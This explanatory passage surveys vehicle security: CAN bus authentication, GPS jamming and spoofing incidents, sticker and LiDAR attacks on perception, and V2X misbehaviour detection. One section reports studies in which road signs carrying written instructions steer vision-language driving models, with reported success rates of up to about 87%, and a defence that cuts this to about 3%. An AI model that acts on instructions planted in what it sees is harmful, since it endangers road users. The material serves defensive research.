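A CAN message can hold 64 bits of data. A 24-bit authentication tag leaves 40, and a scheme described in *CAN Networks Security in Smart Grids Communication Technologies* (2025) uses a 32-bit tag, which takes up half the space. Each message also needs about 47 bits of overhead, such as its identifier and checksum. With a 24-bit tag, a message with 16 bits of data grows from 63 bits to 87, or by 38%. A full message has to be split in two and grows from 111 bits to 182, or by 64%. If a bus is busy half the time with full messages, tagging all of them makes it busy 82% of the time, and low-priority messages wait longer. Newer versions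 of CAN allow longer messages, which removes much of this problem.

Deciding which control units should share keys is harder. The simplest arrangement is to give them all the same key, but an attacker who takes over one unit can then impersonate any other. In the Jeep's case, a shared key in the entertainment unit would have let the attackers forge brake messages. The alternative is a separate key for each pair of units. With 50 units, that means 1,225 keys, one for each pairwise wire that CAN eliminated, and a sender may have to transmit the same message several times under different keys.

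Serag and colleagues consider this the more fundamental problem. They checked the security extensions for two newer networks, one still in development, and found that both protect against outsiders but not against a compromised unit that holds the shared key. They also describe a promising middle option, in which one monitoring computer has a different key for each unit, so 50 units need only 50 keys. That computer cancels false messages before the other units accept them.

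Some defences need no keys. Only one unit should send messages with a given number, so a special chip in that unit can detect and cancel any message in which another sender uses that number. However, every protected unit needs the extra chip.

Manufacturers can also divide a car's internal network with a gateway, a computer that passes only approved messages between the two parts. It might let the entertainment system read the car's speed but block anything addressed to the brakes. Of these measures, a gateway probably gives the most protection for the effort, because it protects many old control units without changing them. It works only if it is the sole route between the two parts and is itself secure. The car that Koscher and colleagues tested had two networks, but the researchers could use its telematics unit as a bridge because it was connected to both. In 2018, other researchers described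 how they had compromised the gateway in Tesla cars, a weakness that Tesla repaired.

Replacing CAN altogether would fix only some of its security problems. Serag and colleagues traced the known attacks to nine root causes, only two of which are unique to the CAN family. Most of the others come from sharing one channel or from the software in the control units. They compared CAN with newer networks mainly by reading the standards, and did not try the attacks on real equipment. They also found that only five of the 107 defence papers they examined focus on keeping the bus available. Authentication can't ensure availability, because an authentication tag doesn't stop a compromised unit from flooding the bus so that no other unit can transmit.

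In November 2026, *Deterministic Runtime-Adaptive CAN Routing Diversity for Replay Attack Mitigation* (2026) described CAN as having no built-in sender authentication, and noted that AUTOSAR's remedy can add complexity and use scarce resources. There seems to be no public count of the cars that use the remedy. New designs also spread slowly because old cars stay in use for years. *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (acolyer, 2015), a blog post about Koscher's study, put the average age of a car at 7.8 years in Britain and 11.5 in the United States. At that pace, even if every car built from 2027 authenticated its internal messages, millions of cars without that protection would probably still be on American roads in the 2040s, vulnerable to thieves who have already learned to use the internal network.

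## False positions and misled sensors

A car that authenticated every message on its CAN bus would still act on false information from one of its own sensors. If its satellite receiver placed the car on the wrong street, for example, the message reporting that location would still carry a valid authentication tag. Satellite receivers, cameras and laser sensors all measure radio waves or light from outside the car, and anyone nearby can transmit radio waves or shine light at them.

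### How a receiver finds its position

GPS satellites broadcast the time on their atomic clocks and details of their orbits from about 20,000 kilometres up. The signal takes roughly 0.07 seconds to reach the ground. The receiver subtracts the time when the signal left from the time when it arrived, then multiplies by the speed of light to get its range, meaning its distance from that satellite. Light is so fast that tiny errors matter. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) changes the range by

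300,000,000 m/s × 0.0000001 s = 30 m,

which is enough to put a car on the wrong road.

An ordinary receiver's own clock is wrong by much more than that. The receiver therefore has four unknowns, its clock error and its three coordinates, and needs an equation from each of four satellites:

measured range = true distance + speed of light × clock error.

A straight road with a radio transmitter at each end shows how this works in one dimension. A car between the transmitters uses their two signals to calculate two unknowns, its position and its clock error. The calculated position depends entirely on the difference between the signals' arrival times. If both signals arrive 100 nanoseconds late, the calculated clock error changes but the position doesn't. If only one is late, the position moves by 15 metres, because each metre further from one transmitter is a metre closer to the other.

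Nothing in the traditional civilian satellite navigation signal proves that it came from a satellite. Its format is public so that any company can build a receiver. The signal is weaker than the background radio noise when it reaches the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily send a stronger one.

The US military built GPS with enemies in mind, and it encrypts the signals meant for its own forces. It left the civilian signal open so that anyone could use it, and shipping, aviation and car makers later came to depend on it. Inexperience with attackers therefore doesn't explain why the signal was left open, though it may explain why those industries relied on it.

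The two main forms of interference with satellite positioning are jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position and usually reports the loss. Safety engineers already plan for this because a broken antenna has the same effect. Spoofing makes the receiver report a plausible but wrong position, which a crew may not notice until it conflicts with another source of information.

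### Aircraft and ships in 2025 and 2026

Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported that jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation disrupted nearly 123,000 flights by 365 airlines between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). In April, the interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region. The six governments traced it to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg and two other places in Russia. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Todd Humphreys ties much of the Russian activity to the war in Ukraine, but thinks an offensive purpose is more likely where the source is far from the front.

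The problem has since spread. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, revised its safety bulletin in July 2026 to warn that jamming and spoofing are becoming more severe and sophisticated. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, lists affected airspace well outside the regions in EASA's bulletin, including parts of Brazil, Argentina and India.

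Jamming seems to be much more common than spoofing. Slides from a workshop held by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026), give monthly detections from December 2025 to May 2026 that total about 11,250 cases of jamming and 2,150 of spoofing. Pilot reports each month equalled only 2.6% to 8.1% of the detected events, so any count that relies on pilots will be far too low. Spoofing can also have effects that outlast the false signal. The slides include an analysis of persistent navigation problems on 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea.

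The evidence about who caused a particular incident is often weaker than headlines suggest. At about 6 pm on 9 November 2026, dozens of aircraft near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost GPS signal for around 20 minutes (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack*). Dutch air traffic control confirmed that seven aircraft had navigation problems on approach and that all seven landed safely with help from controllers. Its spokesperson called jamming plausible (Hart van Nederland, 2026, *Tientallen vliegtuigen verloren gps-signaal boven Schiphol*). Data analyst John Wiseman placed the probable source in the North Sea north of the island of Texel, at about sea level, which suggests a ship, and Russian ships were sailing there at the time.

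RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) goes further and calls the incident a Russian attack on NATO countries. RNTF campaigns for backups to GPS, and it infers the Russian navy's responsibility from which ships were nearby. It also calls the incident the first time in memory that jamming had reached so far west of Kaliningrad, but Gore-Langton reports that it was the second large case in Dutch airspace that year.

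Later that month, a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio in Finland had to climb away when interference disrupted its approach. It landed on time from another direction. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports two explanations for interference over Stockholm in the same period. A Danish naval officer mostly suspected Russia and an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic that had turned off its tracker, though both could be right.

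Spoofing was the suspected cause in the Gulf, where the Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites reports of more than 700 affected flights by March 2026.

Ships have had similar trouble. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach in California made radio calls during an episode of GPS interference late on 29 January 2026. Accidents are harder to attribute to interference. When the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025, analysts at the maritime data company Windward suspected interference with its GPS. A month later, two tankers collided near the Strait of Hormuz while many ships there were reporting false positions, but the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the tankers.

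### From light to a list of objects

A self-driving car also needs to know what is around it. Some of its software turns sensor data into a list of objects, with entries such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, walking left", and its planning software works from that list rather than directly from images.

A camera supplies a grid of colour and brightness values. A neural network searches the grid and draws boxes around what it finds, each with a label and a confidence score. The system discards boxes that score below a threshold.

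*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that LiDAR, a laser sensor, measures distance by firing rapid pulses at many fixed angles and timing their reflections. A pulse that returns after 100 nanoseconds has reflected off something 15 metres away. Each reflection becomes a point with three coordinates and a brightness, and the points together form a 3D picture called a point cloud. Software then groups nearby points into objects, using either simple geometry or a neural network.

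Many cars carry several types of sensor because each has different strengths. According to the survey *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026), cameras capture rich detail but work poorly in low light. LiDAR measures distance accurately in the dark, and radar still works in bad weather.

A neural network learns to recognise stop signs from a large set of labelled example images, without an engineer writing the rule it uses. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. It then works well on images that resemble the examples, which can include signs that are dirty, faded or half hidden by a branch. The network also produces an answer for an image unlike any of the examples, sometimes with high confidence. Training therefore protects well against chance variations, as a checksum does for a message, but an attacker can look for an input that the examples didn't cover.

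### From stickers to a vanished pedestrian

In 2018, researchers misled a sign-recognition network by putting black-and-white stickers on a real stop sign. They reported that the network misread the sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car, but they had trained the network themselves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported attacks that worked consistently against a commercial system in real driving conditions, and described this as a first.

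The NIS Cooperation Group describes how other researchers used images instead of physical objects to mislead cars in 2020. They projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, and a commercial driver-assistance system braked for it. They also embedded a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, which made a car stop in the middle of the road. These "phantoms" leave no evidence for investigators.

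Earlier attacks on LiDAR had worked only at very short range, on targets that were standing still or moving at 5 km/h or less. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested such attacks in more realistic conditions. They put their equipment beside a straight, flat private road, with a pedestrian standing nearby, outside the lane. A car with a LiDAR on its roof approached from up to 110 metres away, at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed.

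They tested two sensors this way. One had pulse fingerprinting, which helps a LiDAR tell its own reflections from those of other LiDARs. The table shows how often the object detector normally detected the pedestrian, and how often the attack hid the pedestrian at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: seen normally | No fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: seen normally | Fingerprinting: attack success |
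|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |

The result for the sensor without fingerprinting is alarming. At 60 km/h a car needs about 20 metres to brake, plus another 17 metres for every second before the brakes go on, so it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who appears in the object list only at 20 metres. The result for the other sensor is harder to interpret because, at 20 to 40 metres, the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time even without an attack. A 50% success rate at that range is therefore weak evidence of the attack's effect.

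No self-driving software controlled the car in these fast runs. Sato and colleagues tested a small self-driving vehicle separately, at much lower speeds. It normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that wasn't there and stayed there until the attack ended. The NIS Cooperation Group's summary merges the fast and slow tests, which makes it sound as if a self-driving car had failed at 60 km/h. Nobody has shown such a failure yet, although the results make it plausible. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that their equipment is costly and that robotaxi companies may have private defences. They informed companies that use LiDAR before publishing.

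### Published sign attacks on four commercial cars

Attacks that succeed against a researcher's own network may fail against a product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for a 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked this for stickers that hide signs. They rebuilt, in two versions each, the three published methods that had already worked on networks other than the ones used to design them. They tested these on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from top-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of method, version, car and sign.

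The tests took place on sunny afternoons in an empty rooftop car park, with the cars driven at 5 mph and three runs for each combination. Every car recognised every unaltered sign. The stickers failed in 28 of the 30 combinations, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar networks. The method with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

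Both successful attacks were on stop sign detection in the same car model, and both worked in all three runs. One used a method whose paper reported a success rate of only 18.9%. Published success rates were therefore almost no help in predicting which product would fail, and the average of 6.67% understates the risk to owners of that model. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to its manufacturer.

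They also found that three of the four cars remember signs. In one test they showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as present. This makes hiding a sign harder. Suppose a car gets ten independent looks at a stop sign and a sticker hides it in 85% of them, about the rate in the 2018 experiment. The chance that it stays hidden every time is

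0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20,

so the car still registers the sign 80% of the time. Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs. If a fake fools the car in only 15% of looks, the chance that it registers at least once is also 80%. Real looks are not independent, since one video frame closely resembles the next, but the imbalance remains. A designer who adds memory to cope with passing lorries also makes the car hold on to its mistakes.

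Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the stickers failed, but their results give this limited support. The one car without memory resisted all six stickers they tried on it, while the car that was fooled did remember stop signs. Differences between the manufacturers' recognition networks probably matter at least as much.

### Driving systems that read instructions

Some experimental vehicles use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. These models can reason about situations their designers never anticipated, such as a handwritten detour notice, but they may also treat the text on a sign as an instruction.

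*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with signs that carried misleading written instructions. In simulation, the signs changed the decisions of DriveLM, a research driving system, in up to 81.8% of attempts. On a real robotic vehicle, the highest success rate was at least 87%. Simply holding up a sign often failed. When pedestrians were crossing, DriveLM correctly stayed stopped despite signs with instructions to proceed, but changing one sign's appearance reversed that decision. The high success rates assume an attacker who knows the model's standing instructions and can test signs on it beforehand.

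A car can't ignore all the text it sees, because road signs are text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sign that tells traffic to turn right. The car should obey the sign if there is a roadblock ahead, but ignore it if it belongs to a car park or leads off a cliff. The words are the same in each case, and nothing in the image proves who put them there. The CAN bus also lacks authentication, but a manufacturer can't solve the problem for road signs by giving each one a secret key.

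Chang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on conflicts between the user's request and a sign in the scene. Many models read the signs accurately but rarely used them in their decisions, even when the signs gave useful warnings. Models with better spatial perception followed signs more often, but they followed harmful signs more readily than helpful ones. Six existing defences blocked too many useful signs.

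The researchers' defence separates the software that describes the scene from the software that decides what to do, and checks whether a sign makes sense in its surroundings. It preserved more than 95% of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. The main tests used image editing and household tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to driving. Even 3% would be a lot at a busy junction. If 10,000 such vehicles passed a misleading sign there in a day, and each had an independent 3% chance of obeying it, about 300 would.

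### Why nobody has recorded such an attack on a car

Robotaxis and other self-driving vehicles have covered hundreds of millions of miles, according to *Security in Collaborative Driving*, and the NIS Cooperation Group knew of no attack on their onboard AI. That many miles without a random fault would be strong evidence that the fault is rare, but the lack of known attacks doesn't show that the cars can resist one, because it may be that nobody has tried.

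The difference between cars and aircraft probably has more to do with motive than technology. States already own jammers for military use, and one transmitter can affect dozens of aircraft at once, including many it wasn't aimed at. LiDAR spoofing takes expensive equipment and skilled people, and it affects one car at a time. A thief gains nothing from it, and someone who wants to cause a crash has cheaper ways to do so. Sato and colleagues think the likelier attacker is someone who wants to damage the reputation of a self-driving service.

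Written signs could change this calculation because they need no special equipment and one sign can affect every vehicle that reads it. If language models become common in production cars, the lack of recorded attacks so far will be a poor guide to future risk.

### What the defences catch and miss

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one list of objects. It works well when an attack affects only one sensor. For example, a projected image of a pedestrian has no solid body to reflect laser pulses, so LiDAR can reveal that it is fake.

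Fusion still needs a rule for when sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss one pedestrian in 100, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses only one in 10,000. An attacker then has to fool both sensors to hide a real pedestrian, but only one to stop the car with a false one. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the reverse is true, and it misses about one pedestrian in 50 even without an attack.

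In practice, designers give more weight to the sensor they trust most. When LiDAR dominates the fusion, a pedestrian or car missing from the LiDAR data is also left out of the final list of detected objects, which can lead to a collision, according to the 2025 review *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*. Sato and colleagues call fusion "far from being sufficient as a defense" for the same reason.

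A car can use a stored map to check what its sensors detect against the known locations of fixed objects. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop even when its camera doesn't detect the sign, and it can treat a sign that isn't on the map as suspect. However, the map doesn't show pedestrians or new roadworks, and the car must know its own position to use it. Some cars find their position without satellites by matching LiDAR scans to the map, but *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports an attack that caused this method to give wrong positions on a LiDAR-equipped robot during a long drive. Even small position errors matter, because a car usually has less than a metre between its side and the lane marking.

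A consistency check compares each new measurement with data the car already has. For example, the car can check its satellite position against one estimated from wheel speeds and steering, but the errors in that estimate accumulate. If they grow by 1% of the distance travelled, the estimate is accurate to about 10 metres after one kilometre, and a sudden 30-metre jump in the satellite position stands out. After ten kilometres without a reliable position fix, the estimate is accurate only to about 100 metres, and the same 30-metre error passes. Such checks are therefore much better at catching abrupt changes than gradual ones.

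The attacks that Sato and colleagues used to hide objects leave a distinctive random pattern in the point cloud, which software should be able to detect. The researchers recommend that the car slow down when it detects this pattern. Slowing down would prevent the worst crashes, but it would also give attackers a reliable way to hold up traffic, much as the radio-stop signal did on Polish railways.

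LiDAR makers introduced pulse fingerprinting to prevent interference between sensors, not for security. They could strengthen it, but more elaborate fingerprints need more laser pulses. Increasing the laser's total power to supply them could harm people's eyes, and taking power from the measuring pulses would shorten the sensor's range.

For satellite positioning, the most direct remedy is to authenticate the signal. Europe's Galileo system has offered this for free since July 2025. Its satellites attach authentication tags to the orbit and time data they broadcast, and release the key for checking each tag later. The receiver stores the data until the key arrives, then checks the tag. A forger would need the key before its release to create a valid tag for altered data. The receiver can also verify that the key is genuine, because each key links mathematically to earlier ones and ultimately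 to a digital signature.

The authentication tags prove who wrote the data, but not when the signal should have arrived. If someone rebroadcasts genuine signals after a delay, the data still pass the check, but every 100 nanoseconds of delay adds 30 metres to the measured range. Authentication also doesn't stop jamming or protect the many receivers that can't check the tags.

Because satellite signals can be jammed, navigation needs a backup that doesn't use satellites. Britain is building one called eLoran, which uses powerful transmitters on the ground, and France is joining the project. According to RNTF, it will serve the whole North Sea. Ships there could use it with a suitable receiver. Aircraft would need international approval first. ICAO authorised earlier Loran systems for aviation, but RNTF knows of no concerted effort to renew that approval.

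## Signed but false messages, and systems that score whom to believe

If a car's satellite receiver gives the wrong position, its V2X radio broadcasts that position to every equipped vehicle nearby. Schuster and Puch (2026), in *V2X Wardriving*, found what looks like an example while recording V2X messages on German roads. According to its own messages, a Volkswagen ID.4 on a motorway near Munich was driving at over 580 km/h, against traffic and between lanes. The model can't reach a third of that speed, and a positioning fault is a much more likely explanation than an attack. Production Volkswagens sign their V2X messages, so a nearby car that checked only the signature would have found nothing wrong.

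### What a receiver checks

V2X uses digital signatures because its messages come from strangers. The sender signs a message with a private key that stays in the car, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The shared secret keys that can protect a car's internal network wouldn't work for V2X, because a key shared by millions of cars would soon leak.

1. An authority enrols the car and issues it a long-term certificate, which the car uses only to identify itself to the authority.
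2. With that certificate, the car obtains short-lived ones. Each vouches for a public key without naming the car.
3. Several times a second, the car broadcasts its position, speed and heading, signed with the private key that belongs to its current short-lived certificate.
4. A receiving car checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate, that it is still valid, and that the signature matches the message.
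5. If the message passes, the receiving car's software decides whether to warn the driver.

A valid signature shows that the sender is enrolled and that nobody altered the message on the way. This blocks most outsiders. Schuster and Puch found the deeper layers of V2X software hard to test, because many messages need a valid certificate and few people can get one. Certificates can also limit what the holder may send. For instance, a sender needs a certificate that specifically permits warnings that an emergency vehicle is approaching.

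None of these steps checks the message against what is happening on the road. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Misbehavior Detection* notes that even bugs and faulty sensors lead legitimate participants to sign wrong claims.

False messages will matter more as cars adopt cooperative perception. Most of today's messages describe the sender, but with cooperative perception, cars also share what their sensors detect around them. In *CATS*, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025) staged an example at a junction, where one car relied on others to report traffic it couldn't see. A false message described a car running a red light. A self-driving car that acted on this message would brake unnecessarily, and the car behind might hit it. False messages can also distort the timing of traffic lights that adjust to approaching vehicles.

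### Why cars keep changing identity

A car that used one certificate for years would let anyone with a few radio receivers learn where its driver lives and works. Rochester Institute of Technology's *Introduction to Connected Vehicle Security* (2026) explains that the American standard therefore requires pseudonym certificates, which don't reveal the car's permanent identity and typically change every five minutes. Each vehicle needs about 1,040 a year, or 20 a week, so the 297 million vehicles registered in the United States would need 309 billion a year. But a car driven an hour a day changes certificates 84 times a week, so it has to use each of its 20 about four times.

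In Europe, manufacturers decide how to apply the privacy recommendations. Schuster and Puch describe certificates valid for seven days and identifiers that change after the car has been parked and gone to sleep. In *CAMASA* (2026), Iandolo, Savarese and colleagues recorded mostly Volkswagens in the Italian city of Modena and also saw identifiers change during trips.

Recordings by Iandolo and colleagues show that changing a car's identifier hides little from someone with enough receivers. The team collected more than 40 million messages from 18 roadside units in an area of 0.64 square kilometres to reconstruct whole trips for traffic research. If one identifier disappeared and another appeared within 1.5 seconds and about 21 metres, the distance a car travels in that time at 50 km/h, they treated the two as the same car. They left out stretches of ring road where fast, dense traffic made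 the method unreliable, and they acknowledge that it may still join or split some trips wrongly. But it worked well enough on ordinary city streets to produce a public dataset with over 14,000 km of vehicle paths.

Pseudonyms hide a repeat offender better from other drivers than from a network of roadside receivers. A car that receives a false warning on Monday has no such network to track the sender. If the sender is using another certificate by Tuesday, the car can't recognize it as the same one.

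Pseudonyms also allow a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent participants. A car may hold several valid certificates at once so it can switch between them. Rochester Institute of Technology warns that an attacker with access to multiple active identities could fill a junction with vehicles that don't exist.

Computer scientists had described this problem long before V2X reached production cars. In 2002 John Douceur, a Microsoft researcher, argued that a large network can't rule out Sybil attacks in practice unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. V2X has such an authority, but it gives each car many identities because a single identity would expose the driver to tracking. Inexperience with attackers might explain some of the details of this design, but not the choice itself. In *Highway to Hack*, Gesteira Miñarro, Yoshizawa and colleagues (2026) analysed the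 European standards and used simulation to estimate the effects on traffic. They found gaps that allow Sybil attacks and the replay of old messages, a problem that security engineers have understood for decades.

One possible defence is to tie identities to physical journeys. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) proposes that each vehicle sign a record of its route that roadside units can verify. An attacker would then need a believable route for every invented car. But pseudonyms were supposed to prevent such a record of everyone's route, so the scheme has to restrict who can read it.

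### Catching implausible messages

Misbehaviour detection means checking whether a properly signed message is plausible, and reporting senders whose messages are not. Rochester Institute of Technology gives the example of a vehicle that reports moving 300 miles in ten seconds. The ID.4's 580 km/h would fail the same check. Software can also look for two vehicles reported in the same place, or for a car reported where the receiver's camera shows none.

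A receiver can ignore an implausible message at once, but excluding the sender takes more evidence. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) explains that a single failed check usually isn't enough to establish misbehaviour. The detector looks for a pattern of failures over time. Receivers report suspicious senders to an authority, which, unlike other drivers, can link a pseudonym to an enrolled car.

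The authority can then revoke the car's certificates by publishing a list of cancelled ones, which every receiver has to download. Europe relies more on passive revocation, in which the authority stops issuing new certificates to the car. This needs no list, but a car with a seven-day certificate could keep sending messages that receivers accept for up to a week.

Simple checks work well against crudely invented vehicles. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on four types of simulated Sybil attack, using a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A detector with fixed thresholds scored 98.9% when the invented vehicles moved at random, but only 52.4% when they repeated the earlier movements of real cars, which obey the laws of physics.

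Xu and colleagues' own detector looks for the real vehicle behind invented identities by analysing how identities behave together over time. The table shows results for a simulated attack that fakes congestion. The last column applies each false-accusation rate to a million vehicles, assuming for illustration that one in 10,000 misbehaves.

| Detector | Attackers found | Honest senders accused | Honest vehicles accused per million |
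|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil-TraceGuard | 96.9% | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| Convolutional neural network | 96.9% | 18.5% | 185,000 |
| Recurrent neural network (BiLSTM) | 96.6% | 37.0% | 370,000 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 60.2% | 5.0% | 50,000 |

The first three detectors found almost the same share of attackers, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only detection rates. But even Sybil-TraceGuard, which had the best result in the table, would cause trouble on real roads. With 100 offenders among the million vehicles, it would find 97 but also accuse 1,600 honest vehicles, so about 94% of its accusations would be wrong.

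This problem doesn't show up in the benchmarks because they contain far more offenders. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) reports that 30% of vehicles misbehave in VeReMi, the collection of simulated V2X messages that Xu and colleagues used. At that rate, the same detector would make about 291,000 correct accusations per million vehicles and only 1,100 false ones.

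Waiting for a second failure greatly reduces false accusations if the errors are independent. The chance of wrongly flagging an honest car twice is then 0.0016 × 0.0016, or fewer than three in a million, while the detector still finds 94 of the 100 offenders. As with backup brakes, the calculation fails if one cause produces both errors. A commuter who drives past the same tall buildings every morning, where reflections disturb the satellite signals, could fail the same check every day.

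All these rates come from simulated traffic. Xu and colleagues knew from the simulator's records which vehicle was behind each identity, but nobody has such records on a real road. They also ran the competing detectors themselves, which may have favoured their own. The newest version of the benchmark, which VeReMi's *Datasets* dates to 2026, has more modern traffic scenarios and a wider range of attacks, but it is also simulated. Real recordings such as those from Modena could at least show how often honest cars fail plausibility checks, which may be the most important figure.

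### Turning reports into a score

An authority that receives many reports about a sender, some good and some bad, needs a way to combine them. A reputation score is a number summarising a participant's past conduct, used to decide how far to believe it. A widely used formula, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002 for online markets, is

expected trust = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2),

where r is the number of good reports and s the number of bad ones. A car with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones gets

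(8 + 1)/(8 + 2 + 2) = 9/12 = 0.75.

The name "beta reputation" comes from the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Suppose each sender has a fixed chance of behaving well, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any reports arrive. The formula gives the best estimate of that chance after r good reports and s bad ones. In effect, everyone starts with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. A newcomer scores 1/2, and a single good report raises the score only to 2/3. With 80 good reports and 20 bad ones, the score is 0.79, close to the actual 80%, because the imaginary reports now have little effect.

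The formula assumes that a participant cannot discard its record. A car with 2 good reports and 8 bad ones scores 0.25, but if it can come back as a newcomer it scores 0.5. A bad score is then no punishment unless getting a new identity is more trouble than it is worth. Some online communities address this by starting newcomers near zero. Under that rule, if V2X drivers kept the scores themselves, they would distrust almost everyone, because a car looks like a newcomer every time it changes certificate.

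The formula also treats every report as separate evidence. Suppose ten cars report the car with the 0.75 score because they all checked its position against the same faulty roadside sensor. Its score falls to 9/22, or 0.41. The ten reports share one source and should count as one, which would lower the score only to 9/13, or 0.69. One party with ten identities can distort a score in the same way.

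Researchers describe four main ways in which people defeat reputation scores: false praise, false accusation, good conduct followed by betrayal, and re-entry under a new name. Making new identities difficult to obtain hinders re-entry, and using independent reporters hinders false praise and accusation. Neither measure stops a participant who behaves well at first and then betrays that trust. An operator can give old reports less weight so that the score drops faster when conduct changes, but then old offences also count for less.

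### A voting system for vehicles

Asavisanu and colleagues designed CATS to address all four problems. When a car receives shared sensor data, it compares them with its own. It votes for the sender if the two agree, votes against it if they clearly conflict, and doesn't vote if it can't see the place the data describe.

The votes go to a central authority that knows each car's real identity, so changing pseudonyms doesn't erase a bad record. The authority limits how often one car may vote. It also counts all accusations within a short period as one incident, so ten witnesses to the same error don't get a car banned. A car whose reputation falls slightly becomes "untrusted": others check its data but don't act on it. The car can recover by sending accurate data. The authority bans it only after accusations in separate periods, and repeated bans last longer.

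Asavisanu and colleagues tested CATS in simulations of Berlin and Boston, with more than 27,000 vehicles on the road at a time. Some of the misbehaving vehicles had faulty sensors, while others alternated between good and bad data to avoid detection. In the Boston runs with 5% misbehaving vehicles, cars accepted 0.055% of the bad messages and rejected 0.68% of the good ones. With 20% misbehaving, those figures rose to 0.27% and 2.8%. Without the "untrusted" state, cars in the 5% runs accepted 11 times as many bad messages. On average, the authority banned a misbehaving vehicle in under a minute.

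These numbers are impressive, but they come from an ideal city where every vehicle had V2X, no message was lost, and nobody attacked the sensors that the voters relied on. CATS also moves the privacy problem to the authority. Other drivers learn little about a car, but each vote shows the authority that two particular cars met, and Asavisanu and colleagues assume that it won't use the votes to work out where people travel.

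### How few vehicles broadcast in 2026

The assumption that every vehicle has V2X is far from true. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) says deployment "remains limited" after several decades of research.

China has gone furthest in deploying C-V2X. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) counts over 11,000 roadside units and 20 cities with full coverage, but fewer than 30 mass-production vehicle models with the equipment. About 4% of vehicles had it in 2025. TechInsights forecasts around 25% by 2030, provided the government requires manufacturers to install it.

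Most of the activity in Europe comes from Volkswagen. Its *A milestone for greater road safety* reports production of more than two million V2X cars for the European market. The EU alone has roughly 250 million cars. As of 2024, BMW and Mercedes-Benz offered similar features over the mobile phone network instead of direct radio, according to *V2AIX* (2024), so their cars and Volkswagen's couldn't warn each other directly. Conflicting policies in the EU and India are slowing adoption further, according to TechInsights (2026).

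The United States is at an earlier stage. Its Department of Transportation has a national plan with targets up to 2036, according to the market research firm Global Market Insights. 5GAA, an industry association that promotes the technology, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that a first "Day One Deployment District" in Atlanta has shown that large-scale deployment is realistic, but one district is weak evidence for that.

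Direct warnings between cars work only if both cars have V2X equipment. If 4% of cars have it and they are spread evenly, both cars have it in only 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of encounters, or one in 625. At 25%, it would be one in 16. Witnesses are also scarce. If 20 cars are close enough to check a claim, the chance that at least two of them have V2X is about 19% when 4% of all cars do. A system like CATS, which relies on comparing witnesses, would often have too few to compare.

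Low deployment also limits the harm. In Volkswagen's system, a V2X message can trigger a dashboard warning, and the driver decides how to respond. An attacker has few cars to mislead and little to gain, so a lack of known attacks is as weak a test of the defences here as it is for self-driving cars' sensors.

### False reports to navigation apps

Navigation apps are a better test because they have acted on reports from huge numbers of strangers for years. Waze and Google Maps detect traffic jams from the positions and speeds of users' phones, and Waze users can also report accidents and other hazards.

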